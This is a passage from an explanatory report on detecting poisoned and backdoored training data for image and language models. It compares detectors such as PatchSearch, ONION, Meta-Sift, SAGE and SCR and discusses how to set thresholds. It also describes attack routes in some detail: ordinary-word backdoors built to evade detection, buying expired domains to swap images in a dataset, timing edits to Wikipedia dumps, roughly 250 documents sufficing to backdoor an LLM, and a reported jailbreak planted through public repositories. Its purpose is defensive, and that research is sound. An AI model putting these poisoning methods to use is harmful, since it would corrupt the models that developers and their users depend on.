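PatchSearch, the method that Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, propose, tests what a region of an image does to a helper model. It takes in unlabelled images and returns a list of suspected poison:

1. Train a helper model on the suspect images and sort their representations into 1,000 clusters.
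2. For a given image, find the region that did most to put it in its cluster, and cut out a square around that region.
3. Paste the square onto 1,000 other images. The poison score is the number of these that move to the first image's cluster.
4. Score two random images per cluster, drop the quarter of the clusters with the lowest scores, and repeat until none remain.
5. Use the 20 highest-scoring squares to train a classifier that recognises images containing such a patch, then remove every image it flags.

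Pasting a square that contains the yellow sticker from a poisoned photograph might move 900 of the 1,000 images, while pasting a square of ordinary foliage might move 5. The fourth step saves time because PatchSearch scores only about 6% of the images. The fifth step finds poisoned images that the search skipped.

Tejankar and colleagues tested PatchSearch on about 127,000 photographs, with a patch covering roughly 5% of each poisoned image. Recall was 98% to 99%, and precision was 48% to 60%. In one test where 0.5% of the data was poisoned, the attack success rate fell from 34.5% to 0.8%, close to the 0.5% for a model trained on clean data. When the data contained no poison, PatchSearch removed about 5% of it. At that rate, the sign company would lose 300 of its 6,000 photographs on a night without an attack.

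PatchSearch works only if the helper model learns the backdoor well. One combination of network and training method learned it too weakly for PatchSearch to find the poison, so Tejankar and colleagues filtered the data with a different network. PatchSearch also assumes that the patch is smaller than the objects in the picture. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, note that it covers only visible patches, not subtle changes to the pixels.

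### Words that occur too often with one label

Text is easier to search because it already consists of words, which a pipeline can count without a helper model. If a word has nothing to do with the label, the share of its samples that carry a given label should be close to that label's share of the whole dataset. The z-score measures the difference in standard errors:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

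Here n is the number of samples that contain the word or phrase, p̂ is the share of those samples with the label, and p₀ is the expected share. Suppose a phrase occurs in 40 film reviews, 38 of them labelled "positive", and the two labels are equally common. The observed share is 0.95, the expected share is 0.5, and the standard error is √(0.25 / 40) = 0.079. The z-score is 0.45 / 0.079, or about 5.7.

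A single phrase chosen in advance would score above 2.33 by chance only 1% of the time. But a pipeline tests every phrase it finds, so with 28,000 unrelated words, about 280 would exceed that score by chance. The Bonferroni correction raises the threshold by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of tests.

| Words or phrases tested | Threshold for z | "Positive" labels needed among 40 |
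|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 28 |
| 28,000 | 4.96 | 36 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.61 | 38 |
| 100,000,000 | 6.36 | More than 40 |

The phrase in the example only just passes when the pipeline tests a million phrases. With 100 million, no phrase found in 40 reviews could pass, because its z-score can't exceed √40, or 6.32. An exact calculation is more lenient than this approximation for such small counts, but the attacker's pattern still has to recur more often to stand out when the detector considers more patterns.

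### Honest words that also pass the test

The correction removes coincidences but not genuine associations. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, applied it to all 28,000 words in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, and still found a very large number above the threshold, including words as common as "for" and "to". *CKBP v2* (2023) reports 83 such words among 3,852 in a dataset of common-sense statements. Nobody had poisoned either dataset. People who write or choose examples have habits that link certain words to certain labels.

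More data makes this worse. If 52% of the reviews containing a certain word are positive, the word's z-score is 0.4 when it occurs in 100 reviews and 12.6 when it occurs in 100,000. Gardner and colleagues prove that even a slight bias in how people collect examples becomes statistically significant once the dataset is large enough.

He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, therefore look for extreme scores instead of significant ones. They calculate a z-score for every word, find the words whose scores are about 18 standard deviations or more from the average, and discard samples that contain any of these words and have the suspicious label. The table gives recall, then the false positive rate, at a poison rate of 20%.

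| Dataset | Inserted rare words | Inserted sentence | Fixed grammatical structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100%, 0.0% | 100%, 24.6% | 98.8%, 26.5% |
| Offensive posts | 100%, 0.0% | 100%, 3.9% | 98.8%, 1.1% |
| News topics | 100%, 3.6% | 100%, 5.5% | 74.1%, 12.1% |
| Questions and answers | 100%, 0.0% | 100%, 0.3% | 99.5%, 2.9% |

In the last attack, the attacker rewrites sentences to follow one structure and inserts no particular word. Counting words still works fairly well, probably because sentences with the same structure tend to share some words. He et al. also counted grammatical structures, which raised recall on the news data to 92.8%. About 1,560 of the 21,600 poisoned texts remained, and the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time.

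At a poison rate of 1%, the word count found 99.6% of the rewritten texts in the question data, while activation clustering found 0.7%. But the word count also flagged 20.6% of the clean texts, so only about 5% of what it flagged was poison. He et al. chose the limit of 18 after looking at the scores from these same attacks, and another dataset might need a different limit.

### Backdoors made of ordinary words

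An attacker who knows about the z-score can spread the signal over many common words. *BITE* (Gupta, Yan and Ren, 2022) creates clean-label poison by editing only texts that already have the label the attacker wants. At each step, the attack chooses the word whose z-score it can raise most, then inserts or substitutes it wherever a language model predicts it would fit naturally. In film reviews, the first words chosen were "just", "really", "and", "even" and "film". To use the backdoor, the attacker works as many of the chosen words as possible into a new review.

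Gupta and colleagues also tested a defence that deletes every word with a z-score above 3 from the training texts. With 5% poison, attack success fell only from 66.2% to 56.7%. The defence worked better against rewritten sentence structures, lowering attack success from 49.9% to 33.9%.

A search can reduce false alarms by setting aside associations that an earlier model already makes. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025), which looks for backdoors in finished models, excludes words that the original model linked strongly to one label before its final training. The trigger in those tests was the neutral phrase "Tell me seriously." A retraining pipeline could use its last released model in the same way and concentrate on associations that are new in tonight's batch. If that model has already learned the backdoor, this step would exclude the attacker's phrase from the search.

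### Improbable words

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the m words of a text probabilities q₁ to qₘ, each based on the words before it:

perplexity = (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₘ)^(−1/m)

A text of four words with a probability of 0.1 each has a perplexity of 10. Inserting a meaningless word with a probability of 0.00001 raises it to about 63, if the other probabilities stay the same. ONION, a method that *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) describes and tests, deletes each word in turn and records the change:

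suspicion of word i = perplexity of the whole text − perplexity without word i

For the inserted word, the score is 63 − 10 = 53. The same calculation works on program code if the language model was trained on code, as in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023). *WeDef* (2022) set aside data with known answers to choose the threshold, so a live pipeline would need a verified set.

In the comparison by He and colleagues, attacks still succeeded against ONION at least 98% of the time on average on each dataset. ONION missed even rare trigger words, perhaps because the attacker inserted several per text, so deleting any one of them left the text almost as improbable as before.

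Recent results depend mainly on whether the attacker tried to write naturally. *Winter Soldier* (2025) did not try to disguise its poison, and a standard text-quality classifier rated all of it as low quality. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), the poison was more predictable than the clean data. On a set of tweets, for example, its median perplexity was 59, compared with 233 for clean inputs. A filter for high perplexity found 0% to 2.8% of the poison on three datasets, at a false positive rate below 5%. A filter for low perplexity would have ranked the poison well on two of them, but the operator would have to know in advance whether the poison had higher or lower perplexity than the clean data.

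### Near-duplicates

Near-duplicate search looks for whole samples repeated with small changes. It compares summaries that change little when the sample changes little. For an image, a perceptual hash might shrink the picture to 8 by 8 grey squares and record whether each is brighter than the average. Two pictures are near-duplicates if few of the 64 answers differ. For text, the pipeline can list every sequence of three consecutive words and calculate:

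similarity = sequences in both texts / sequences in either text

A text of 20 different words has 18 three-word sequences. Replacing one word in the middle changes three of them, so the two versions share 15 of 21 distinct sequences, a similarity of 0.71. Unrelated texts usually score close to 0.

Searching for near-duplicates works well for poison that consists of one picture with 40 slight variations. It could also catch an attacker who pastes yellow squares onto photographs the company already has, since each altered picture would match its original but carry a different label. It would miss 60 new photographs of different signs with the square added, because the square is only a small part of each picture. Near-duplicates that aren't poison are also common. Gupta and Passerone describe a pipeline for web images that removes near-duplicates to make the data more varied, which shrinks the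 collection by 10% to 20%.

### Topics, styles and dates

A backdoor trigger doesn't have to be a fixed sequence of words or pixels. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes attacks that use sentence structure, a concept already present in the data, or any date after a certain day as triggers. *ToxScreen* (2026) includes one backdoor that responds to paraphrased instructions and another that responds to a named entity in the right context. A date backdoor could involve hundreds of different dates, each too rare to stand out in a word count unless the operator thought to group them.

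*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested filters on poisoned examples that had only a topic in common. After removing duplicates, the researchers set three anomaly detectors to flag the most unusual 2% of examples and had a language model judge example quality. Most configurations found none of the poison, which consisted of ordinary questions and answers on subjects that belonged in the dataset. He et al. suggest counting additional features as new attacks appear, but they did not test backdoors based on writing style.

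### Matching known attacks

A pipeline can also compare samples with signatures, which are stored descriptions of known attacks. A signature can be as simple as the hash of a poisoned file or a list of suspicious words, or it can be a classifier trained on known poison. Gupta and Passerone trained such a classifier on 100 images, some clean and some altered with one kind of computed noise, and it sorted the other 900 without error. The test favoured the classifier because the altered images in both groups came from the same attack.

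In *SafeTune*, Rezakhani, Mashnoor and colleagues (2026) show that searching for a repeated pattern can achieve little on code. They filtered training data for models that write hardware designs, where the poison adds malicious circuits. They used a language model to generate 2,500 variants of 70 known examples, trained a network to recognise the structure of such circuits, and removed the designs it flagged. They also replaced each written instruction with its least suspicious-looking paraphrase. Attack success fell only from 94% to 91% on one model and from 96% to 94% on another. Rewording users' instructions when the model was in use lowered it to 37% and 40%, even without filtering the training data.

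An exact signature rarely flags clean data, and a match identifies the attack, but an attacker can evade it by changing the yellow square to a blue triangle. Searches for unknown patterns could find both triggers, but with many more false alarms. Signatures are most useful after an incident, when the sign company knows about the yellow square and can search every stored batch for it, including batches that passed all the checks when they arrived.

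## How detectors compare in tests, and what verified examples add

Most results so far come from the detectors' own developers, who chose the attacks, datasets and rival methods. In a fair comparison, researchers test several detectors on the same poisoned data and report the attack success rate, the accuracy of the retrained model and the number of samples removed. The attack success rate alone can't show whether a detector is useful, because a filter could stop every attack by discarding all the data.

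### A test of 15 defences

In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences and retested 15 of the methods in about 3,000 experiments. Most of the 15 repair a model or change how it trains, but a few inspect the data. The table gives averages for three methods at a poison rate of 1% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Method | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
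|---|---|---|
| AIBD (repairs trained models) | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| Meta-Sift (selects clean samples) | 22.7% | 12.3% |
| Spectral signatures | 63.5% | 57.9% |

AIBD had the lowest attack success, but only because the model had lost almost everything it learned. Meta-Sift's accuracy was little better, at 12.6% even without poisoned data. But on ImageNet-1K, a collection of over a million photographs, Meta-Sift was the only method that worked, with attack success of at most 1% and accuracy of roughly 66% to 80%.

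Abad and colleagues used each method's default settings and acknowledge that this probably understates how well some of them perform. Default settings are still realistic, since an operator who doesn't know which samples are poisoned has little basis for tuning them. The survey also gives reasons to distrust published scores. Over 73% of the defences were tested on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, only about 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence, and about 5% reported running times. When the researchers repeated one attack ten times, its success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences.

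### Selecting a clean subset

Many detectors need a set of clean samples for comparison. A company that gets all its data from strangers has to select that set from the suspect data. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, proposed a way to do this. If a model trains only on clean photographs, it will read the attacker's altered stop signs as stop signs, so its loss on the false label "speed limit" will be high. Meta-Sift therefore looks for the part B of the data that makes the loss on the remaining data as large as possible:

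max over B of Σ L(F(xᵢ; θ_B), yᵢ), summed over all samples i outside B

Here θ_B is the parameters of a model trained only on B, which must contain at least half of the data. Trying every B would take far too long, so Meta-Sift trains a small second network that gives each sample a weight between 0 and 1 according to its loss, and the main model learns most from samples with high weights. After five runs, Meta-Sift averages the weights over randomly cropped, rotated and blurred copies of each image and keeps the highest-weighted images in each class.

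On CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images, none of them poisoned, under each of 12 attacks, and took about 500 seconds. Five older scoring methods usually selected some poisoned images and sometimes did worse than random selection. Larger selections are less reliable. On German traffic signs, precision against one clean-label backdoor stayed high only up to about 2,000 images, or 5% of the data. Meta-Sift can therefore supply a reference set, but it doesn't sort the whole dataset into clean and poisoned samples.

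### What human inspectors missed

People can inspect images by hand instead of using a detector. Zeng and colleagues tested this with the 48 professional annotators mentioned earlier, whom they recruited from three data-labelling companies. They prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and poisoned 100 images in each set, using a different attack for each set. Three annotators inspected each set, and no annotator saw more than one.

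The annotators found about 92% of the images that had only a false label and 89% of those that also had altered content. The miss rate of over 86% applies only to attacks that alter the content and leave the label correct. They flagged 9% of the clean images overall. At these rates, an annotator would flag about 14 poisoned and 82 clean images in a set with clean-label poison, which is only slightly better than choosing at random.

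The 86% figure comes from five attacks, and so from 15 of the 48 annotators, who looked at 32-by-32-pixel images. People might notice more in full-sized photographs. But many clean-label attacks change each pixel by at most a few brightness levels, and there is little reason to expect people to see such changes unaided at any image size.

### When the clean set contains poison

If inspectors miss this much poison, some will end up in sets that a company believes are clean. Zeng and colleagues tested how this affects five defences. The frequency detector from the previous section found 99.95% of the poisoned images when its 100 reference images were clean, but only 3% when one of them was poisoned. It probably learned that the attacker's white square was a normal feature. After I-BAU, a method for repairing trained models, was applied, the attack succeeded 13% of the time with a clean set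 and 82% of the time when 8 of the set's 1,000 images were poisoned.

The paper's abstract describes all five defences as failing when less than 1% of the set is poisoned, but its results support this only for I-BAU. The frequency detector failed at exactly 1%, and the other three defences were tested at 1%, 3% and 20%. The one tested at 20% lost only about nine percentage points of accuracy. The general warning still holds for the frequency detector, the only one of the five that flags individual samples.

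### SAGE: a vote among verified examples

Han and colleagues take a different approach with their detector, SAGE, which uses verified poisoned images as well as verified clean ones. They reason that an inspection careful enough to certify images as clean will also confirm some as poisoned, and that these can help find more. Their verified set for CIFAR-10 contains 22 images, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones in total.

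A classifier trained on 22 images would simply memorise them, so SAGE trains no part of itself on the verified set. Its helper model learns from CIFAR-100 instead. At each training step, the model sees 200 images with their labels and has to predict the labels of 600 others by a vote, in which more similar images count for more. This teaches it to give similar representations to images of the same kind. SAGE then freezes the model and uses the same vote to score each suspect image x:

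score(x) = Σⱼ exp(τ · sim(x, xⱼ)) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ · sim(x, xⱼ))

The sums run over the verified images xⱼ, with gⱼ = 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one. The similarity sim is the cosine of the angle between two representations and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The number τ, also learned on CIFAR-100, sets how strongly the vote favours the most similar images. SAGE removes x if its score is at least 0.5.

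Suppose τ is 13 and a suspect image has a similarity of 0.8 to both poisoned examples and 0.5 to all 20 clean ones. Its score is 0.83, so SAGE removes it. If the similarity to the poisoned examples were only 0.6, the score would be 0.27 and the image would stay. With c clean and p poisoned examples, the similarity to the poisoned ones has to be higher by at least:

gap = ln(c / p) / τ

The required gap is 0.18 for 20 clean and 2 poisoned examples. The sign company has 40 classes and would need 80 clean examples, which raises the required gap to 0.28. Adding clean examples therefore makes the filter more lenient unless the operator also lowers the cut-off. The paper reports a τ of 13.0 in one test of its chosen design and 3.5 in another. At 3.5, the required gap would be 0.65 even with 20 clean examples.

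### Attacks without a backdoor trigger

Han and colleagues tested SAGE on CIFAR-10 against three targeted clean-label attacks, at three limits on how much the attacker could change each pixel. SAGE removed between 769 and 995 images in total to find the 480 or more of the 500 poisoned images mentioned earlier. The table gives the results for gradient matching with pixel changes of up to 16 brightness levels out of 255. The poison in this attack is designed to push the model's weights in the direction the attacker wants.

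| Filter | Poison found, of 500 | Images removed | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 480 | 897 | 5% | 89.9% |
| EPIC | 60 | 20,174 | 5% | 87.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 39 | 225 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 51 | 1,000 | 40% | 89.5% |

Attacks succeeded equally often against SAGE and EPIC, but EPIC discarded 40% of the training data to get that result and found few of the poisoned images. Each success rate comes from 20 attacks, so 5% means one success, and the difference between 5% and 10% could easily be chance. Meta-Sift does badly partly because Han and colleagues used it in reverse, discarding the 1,000 images it ranked lowest.

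The row for Deep k-NN is puzzling, because removing 225 of 50,000 images should not lower accuracy by five percentage points, and removing 39 of 500 poisoned images should not stop most attacks. Something else probably differed between the runs with and without a filter, and it may also explain part of SAGE's success. A run that removed 900 random images would have shown how much of that success it explains, but the comparison doesn't include one.

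SAGE did less well on Tiny ImageNet, where it found 126 of 250 poisoned images and removed 187 images in total. Successful attacks still fell from six in 20 (30%) to two in 20 (10%), and accuracy did not fall. EPIC removed 40,036 of the 100,000 images and left attack success at 30%.

### Backdoor attacks

The next table covers four clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10, each with 500 poisoned images in one class. The three "Wicked" attacks use known backdoor triggers, but the attacker chooses which images to poison for the greatest effect. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the accuracy.

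| Filter | Narcissus | Wicked-BadNets | Wicked-Blended | Wicked-SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2%, 95.2% | 89.7%, 94.7% | 93.8%, 94.7% | 93.7%, 94.5% |
| SAGE | 13.1%, 92.8% | 27.2%, 94.9% | 46.2%, 94.7% | 34.0%, 94.0% |
| Activation clustering | 4.3%, 90.2% | 89.2%, 94.7% | 93.8%, 94.5% | 93.8%, 94.1% |
| SPECTRE | 12.4%, 90.5% | 89.6%, 94.3% | 56.1%, 94.3% | 76.1%, 94.0% |
| Confusion training | 9.9%, 91.5% | 80.7%, 94.8% | 56.8%, 94.1% | 76.1%, 94.5% |
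| FLARE | 4.5%, 53.6% | 7.0%, 55.1% | 10.2%, 45.9% | 7.2%, 49.4% |

SAGE offers the best compromise between attack success and accuracy on the three Wicked attacks, but the backdoors still work 27% to 46% of the time, which is a successful attack for most practical purposes. Activation clustering, SPECTRE and confusion training all lowered attack success further than SAGE did on Narcissus, but they also reduced accuracy by one to three more percentage points. FLARE's low attack success is of little use because the resulting models misclassify about half of all images.

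### Where the confirmed poison would come from

SAGE's helper model takes half an hour to train, once, and scoring 50,000 images takes four minutes. Confirmed examples of poison, which SAGE also needs, are harder to obtain. In the tests, the researchers drew both poisoned examples from the attack they were trying to detect. A company that has never noticed an attack has no such examples, and ordinary inspection would probably miss clean-label poison. SAGE is most useful after an incident, when investigators have traced a backdoor to a few photographs and want to find the rest.

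Han and colleagues did not test SAGE with errors in the verified set, but the formula suggests it can tolerate few. If two of the 20 examples verified as clean were actually poison from the same attack, a poisoned image equally similar to all four would score below 0.5, no matter how strong that similarity was.

The paper also discusses attackers who adapt to SAGE, but doesn't test any. An attacker doesn't know which images the company will verify and may not have the helper model. But an attacker could make the poisoned images less alike, so that confirming two of them would help little in finding the others. This would probably weaken the attack. All the tests used small photographs, and the helper model may not transfer to medical scans or other unusual images.

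### Different tests give different rankings

A detector's score depends heavily on who tests it and how. Deep k-NN removed 799 of 800 poisoned images in its developers' tests of feature collisions. In *Proactive Disentangled Modeling of Trigger-Object Pairings for Backdoor Defense* (2025), Deep k-NN typically found 75% to 80% of the poison, and almost everything it flagged was poisoned. In the tests by Han and colleagues, it found between 4% and 44% of the poison, and 46% to 91% of what it removed was clean.

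Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, compared nine detectors, including their own, on 12 attacks. SCR trains a helper model on the suspect data and needs 30 clean reference images per class. For each suspect image, it finds the mixture of reference representations from the same class that comes closest to the image's own representation, and subtracts it:

rᵢ = hᵢ − Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ, with every αᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ αᵢⱼ = 1

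Here hᵢ is the suspect image's representation and each hⱼ is the representation of a reference. The subtraction removes harmless variation, such as the difference between electronic and painted speed limit signs. SCR then checks whether the remainders rᵢ of many images in a class shift in the same direction, and flags images only in classes where that shift is unusually strong.

The table gives average recall, the lowest recall for any one attack, and the average false positive rate.

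| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion training | 80.3%, 0%, 2.8% | 62.0%, 0%, 1.3% | 87.0%, 0%, 1.2% |
| SPECTRE | 86.0%, 37.5%, 3.1% | 65.6%, 17.2%, 0.6% | 66.1%, 40.4%, 0.3% |
| FLARE | 41.3%, 0%, 10.3% | 52.7%, 0%, 1.1% | 33.3%, 0%, 0.3% |
| SCR | 99.7%, 98.2%, 2.0% | 99.9%, 99.4%, 0.4% | 99.8%, 98.7%, 0.2% |

A detector could find all the poison in one attack and nearly none in another, which the averages do not show. On CIFAR-10, confusion training found every poisoned image in four attacks and none in two others. One of those two used the adapted blended pattern, although confusion training had found over 90% of such images in earlier tests by other researchers. In one attack, FLARE flagged half of the clean images and less than 1% of the poisoned ones, apparently because it picked the wrong cluster. A similar error could explain the ruined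 models in Han and colleagues' tests of FLARE. SPECTRE did fairly well, but Yang and colleagues had supplied it with the class under attack and the number of poisoned samples.

The SCR tests also included a control that the SAGE tests lack, which was to remove the same number of images from each class at random. Attack success averaged less than 1% after SCR filtered the data, but after random removal it stayed at 94% on CIFAR-10 and about 60% on Tiny ImageNet.

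SCR's developers reported its near-perfect scores themselves. The method also assumes that the attacker targets a single class, and its reference images could be hard to obtain. The sign company would need 1,200 of them. If 10% of a class's images carried clean-label poison, a random sample of 30 from that class would contain about three poisoned images. If inspectors missed 86% of those, two or three would enter the reference set.

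Uneven class sizes can also lower scores. In the handwritten-digit tests by Lin and colleagues, activation clustering's recall fell from 62% to 32% when the ratio between the largest and smallest class rose from 2 to 100. ASSET's recall fell from 88% to 33%, and it flagged over half of the clean images.

### Choosing a threshold

Every detector that gives scores needs a threshold, and an operator with no known poisoned examples can at least set it to give a chosen false positive rate. Lin and colleagues do this with clean calibration images, treating low scores as suspicious. With 999 calibration images and a chosen rate of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score, because a new clean image has a 10 in 1,000 chance of scoring that low.

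This works only if the calibration images and the clean images in the batch are scored in the same way. SCR's threshold is also set for a false positive rate of 1%. But when Yang and colleagues applied the threshold to every class, including those without an unusual shift, SCR flagged 47% to 63% of clean images. SCR had chosen each class's direction to fit the suspect images, so those images scored higher than the references even when they were clean. An operator should therefore measure the false positive rate on a batch that is probably clean before trusting the nominal rate.

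A chosen false positive rate still leaves open whether 1% is too high or too low, which depends on what each error costs. For a single sample with a probability p of being poisoned, removal is worthwhile if:

p > cost of losing a clean sample / (cost of losing a clean sample + cost of keeping a poisoned one)

If keeping a poisoned sample is 99 times as harmful as removing a clean one, the company should remove any sample with more than a 1% probability of being poisoned. SAGE's cut-off of 0.5 would be right only if both errors were equally harmful and its score were a true probability. The score is not a true probability, because 9% of the verified images are poisoned, compared with only 1% of the dataset.

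For a backdoor, the cost of missing one sample depends on how many others the filter misses, because a few may do nothing and 50 may be enough. It is better to estimate the cost for a whole night:

expected cost = q × s × B + n × c

Here q is the probability that a batch contains an attack, s is the probability that the backdoor survives the filter, B is the damage a working backdoor does, n is the number of clean samples removed, and c is the cost of losing one clean sample. Suppose a backdoor costs the sign company €200,000 and a lost photograph costs it €0.20. The other figures in the table are also invented.

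| Threshold | Clean photographs removed | Backdoor survives | Nightly cost, one attack in 1,000 nights | Nightly cost, one attack in 10,000 nights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 30 | 40% | €86 | €14 |
| Medium | 120 | 10% | €44 | €26 |
| Strict | 900 | 8% | €196 | €182 |

The medium threshold is cheapest if attacks come about once in three years, and the loose threshold is cheapest if they come about once in thirty. Nobody knows the true rate, so the company should compare thresholds over a range of plausible rates. It can estimate s by planting known backdoors in a copy of a batch, filtering the copy, training a model on what remains and measuring how often the attack succeeds. The estimate may not hold for an unfamiliar attack.

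Losing a photograph also does more harm in some cases than in others. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) reports that removing 10% of a large collection of captioned images hardly changed the model's performance on clean data. Losing photographs of common stop signs would probably do as little harm, but if the company has just 50 photographs of a rare sign, losing 30 of them could leave the model unable to recognize it. The company could therefore set a higher threshold for rare signs, or have a person review flagged photographs of them instead of discarding them.

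## Screening web-scale and language-model training data

Researchers tested most of the detectors described so far on 50,000 to 100,000 labelled images. Language models and image generators train on up to several billion web pages or captioned images, too many for people to inspect one by one. These collections usually have no class labels, so detectors that work class by class, such as activation clustering, can't screen them.

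The data can also change after someone has chosen it. The makers of an image dataset often publish only a list of web addresses and captions, because storing the pictures would be expensive and could break copyright or privacy rules. Everyone who trains on the dataset downloads the pictures themselves, and the owner of each address decides what it returns. A retraining pipeline that downloads the pictures for every run could therefore train on different data each time, even if the list stays the same.

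### Pictures on expired web domains

When the owner of a web domain stops paying for it, anyone can take over the domain and control every image address on it that a dataset lists. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how much of ten image datasets an attacker could control this way. In LAION-400M, a list of 408 million captioned images, 0.71% of the images were on expired domains. Many of those domains were for sale, and an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the dataset, or about 41,000 images, for $60.

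New datasets have the same problem. Collecting COYO-700M took nearly a year, and some domains expired in the meantime. On the day of its release, 0.1% of its images were already on domains that could be bought for less than $1,000 in total.

Carlini and colleagues tested whether anyone still downloaded these datasets by buying six domains from each one, returning an error message instead of a picture, and logging the requests. They conservatively estimated that an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

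An attacker who buys a domain controls the images but not the captions, which are fixed in the list. The attacker can get around this by replacing images whose captions already contain the right word. Carlini and colleagues simulated this on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, a poison rate of 0.00025%. The attack made a model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of cases. In a second test, it made a safety filter wrongly block a chosen image more than 90% of the time.

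They also looked for signs that someone had already done this, and found none in LAION-400M or in CC3M, an older and smaller dataset. But the LAION-400M result was weak evidence. About 183 million of the dataset's images had changed within a year, presumably nearly all for harmless reasons, and the researchers could examine only a sample of the domains involved.

Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and the text became training data for the language model DeepSeek R1. Users could then bypass some of the model's safety restrictions.

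### Hashes, delays and their costs

Dataset makers can protect against swapped pictures by publishing a content hash with each address, so that the download software can discard any picture that has changed. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the makers of the ten datasets, six of the datasets included these hashes. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared still had none.

Cryptographic hashes completely stop attackers from swapping images after a dataset's makers have listed them, but they also reject images that a website has merely resized or compressed. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched the originals from 2018. A strict check would therefore discard 62% of the surviving images. A perceptual hash tolerates small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned image that passes it. Neither kind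 of hash helps if the image was already poisoned when it was listed.

Text that anyone can edit has a related weakness. Many language datasets include Wikipedia, which publishes copies of all its articles on fixed dates. Moderators usually remove vandalism quickly, but the copy keeps any edit that is live when it is made. Articles are copied in a predictable order, so an attacker can time edits to be included. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get harmful edits into 6.5% of English articles this way. Their estimate ignores edit limits and account blocks, which would probably stop an attacker much sooner.

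"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" proposes two changes to keep vandalism out of the copies of its articles that Wikipedia publishes. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over 24 hours. Moderators take about 2.5 hours on average to notice vandalism, so this would protect roughly 1 − 2.5/24, or 90%, of articles from an edit made at a random time. Wikipedia could also hold each copy for a day and apply moderators' corrections before publishing it. Moderators reverse about half of all vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would leave a fifth as much vandalism in the copy.

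A retraining pipeline can use the same delay for any source that other people correct, but it loses this protection if it trains on new pages within minutes. Most of the web has no moderators to wait for. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting a captioned image only if it appears on many different websites, which would force an attacker to control many of them. But this would also exclude most original material, since a new photograph usually appears in one place first.

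### How many documents a backdoor needs

Researchers used to express the amount of data an attacker must poison as a share of the training data. For a large language model, even 0.1% is hundreds of millions of words or more. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the data in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

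Souly and colleagues trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the weights and biases). Each model received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common estimate of the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing. The largest model therefore trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. The researchers also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and double that amount per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and repeated each of the 24 combinations of model size, data quantity and number of poisoned documents three times, which gave 72 models.

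The researchers used a harmless backdoor, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase. They measured the perplexity of the model's output with and without the phrase, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 for every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

| Model | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of the tokens |
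|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Two other sets of experiments gave similar results. Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, on data that made it switch from English to German after a certain phrase. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, but attack success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model was trained on. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a chat model with 8 billion parameters, to comply with harmful requests when the phrase was present. Raising the number of clean samples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned samples required.

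### What the 250 documents do not show

The pretraining result covers only backdoors that Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, describes as simple and designed to trigger low-stakes behaviours. Producing gibberish is probably easier to learn than a behaviour such as inserting a subtle security flaw into code for one particular user. The fine-tuning experiments did produce harmful behaviour, but the attacker needed access to the much smaller and usually private data used in the last stages of training.

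It is also unknown whether the backdoors would survive the training that developers do after pretraining to make a language model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues did not test this, and they consider earlier findings inconclusive. In the Pythia experiments, at least 1,700 further training steps on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, and the rate depended on how the poison had been distributed.

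The number of documents needed may also increase with model size. Since 100 documents failed and 250 succeeded, the requirement could have risen from just over 100 for the smallest model to just under 250 for the largest. The backdoors took hold at similar points in training for all sizes, which makes such a rise less likely but doesn't rule it out. If the requirement kept growing at that rate, a model with 5 trillion parameters would need about 1,500 documents. That would still be a small number for an attacker to write, so the main practical conclusion would hold even with this growth.

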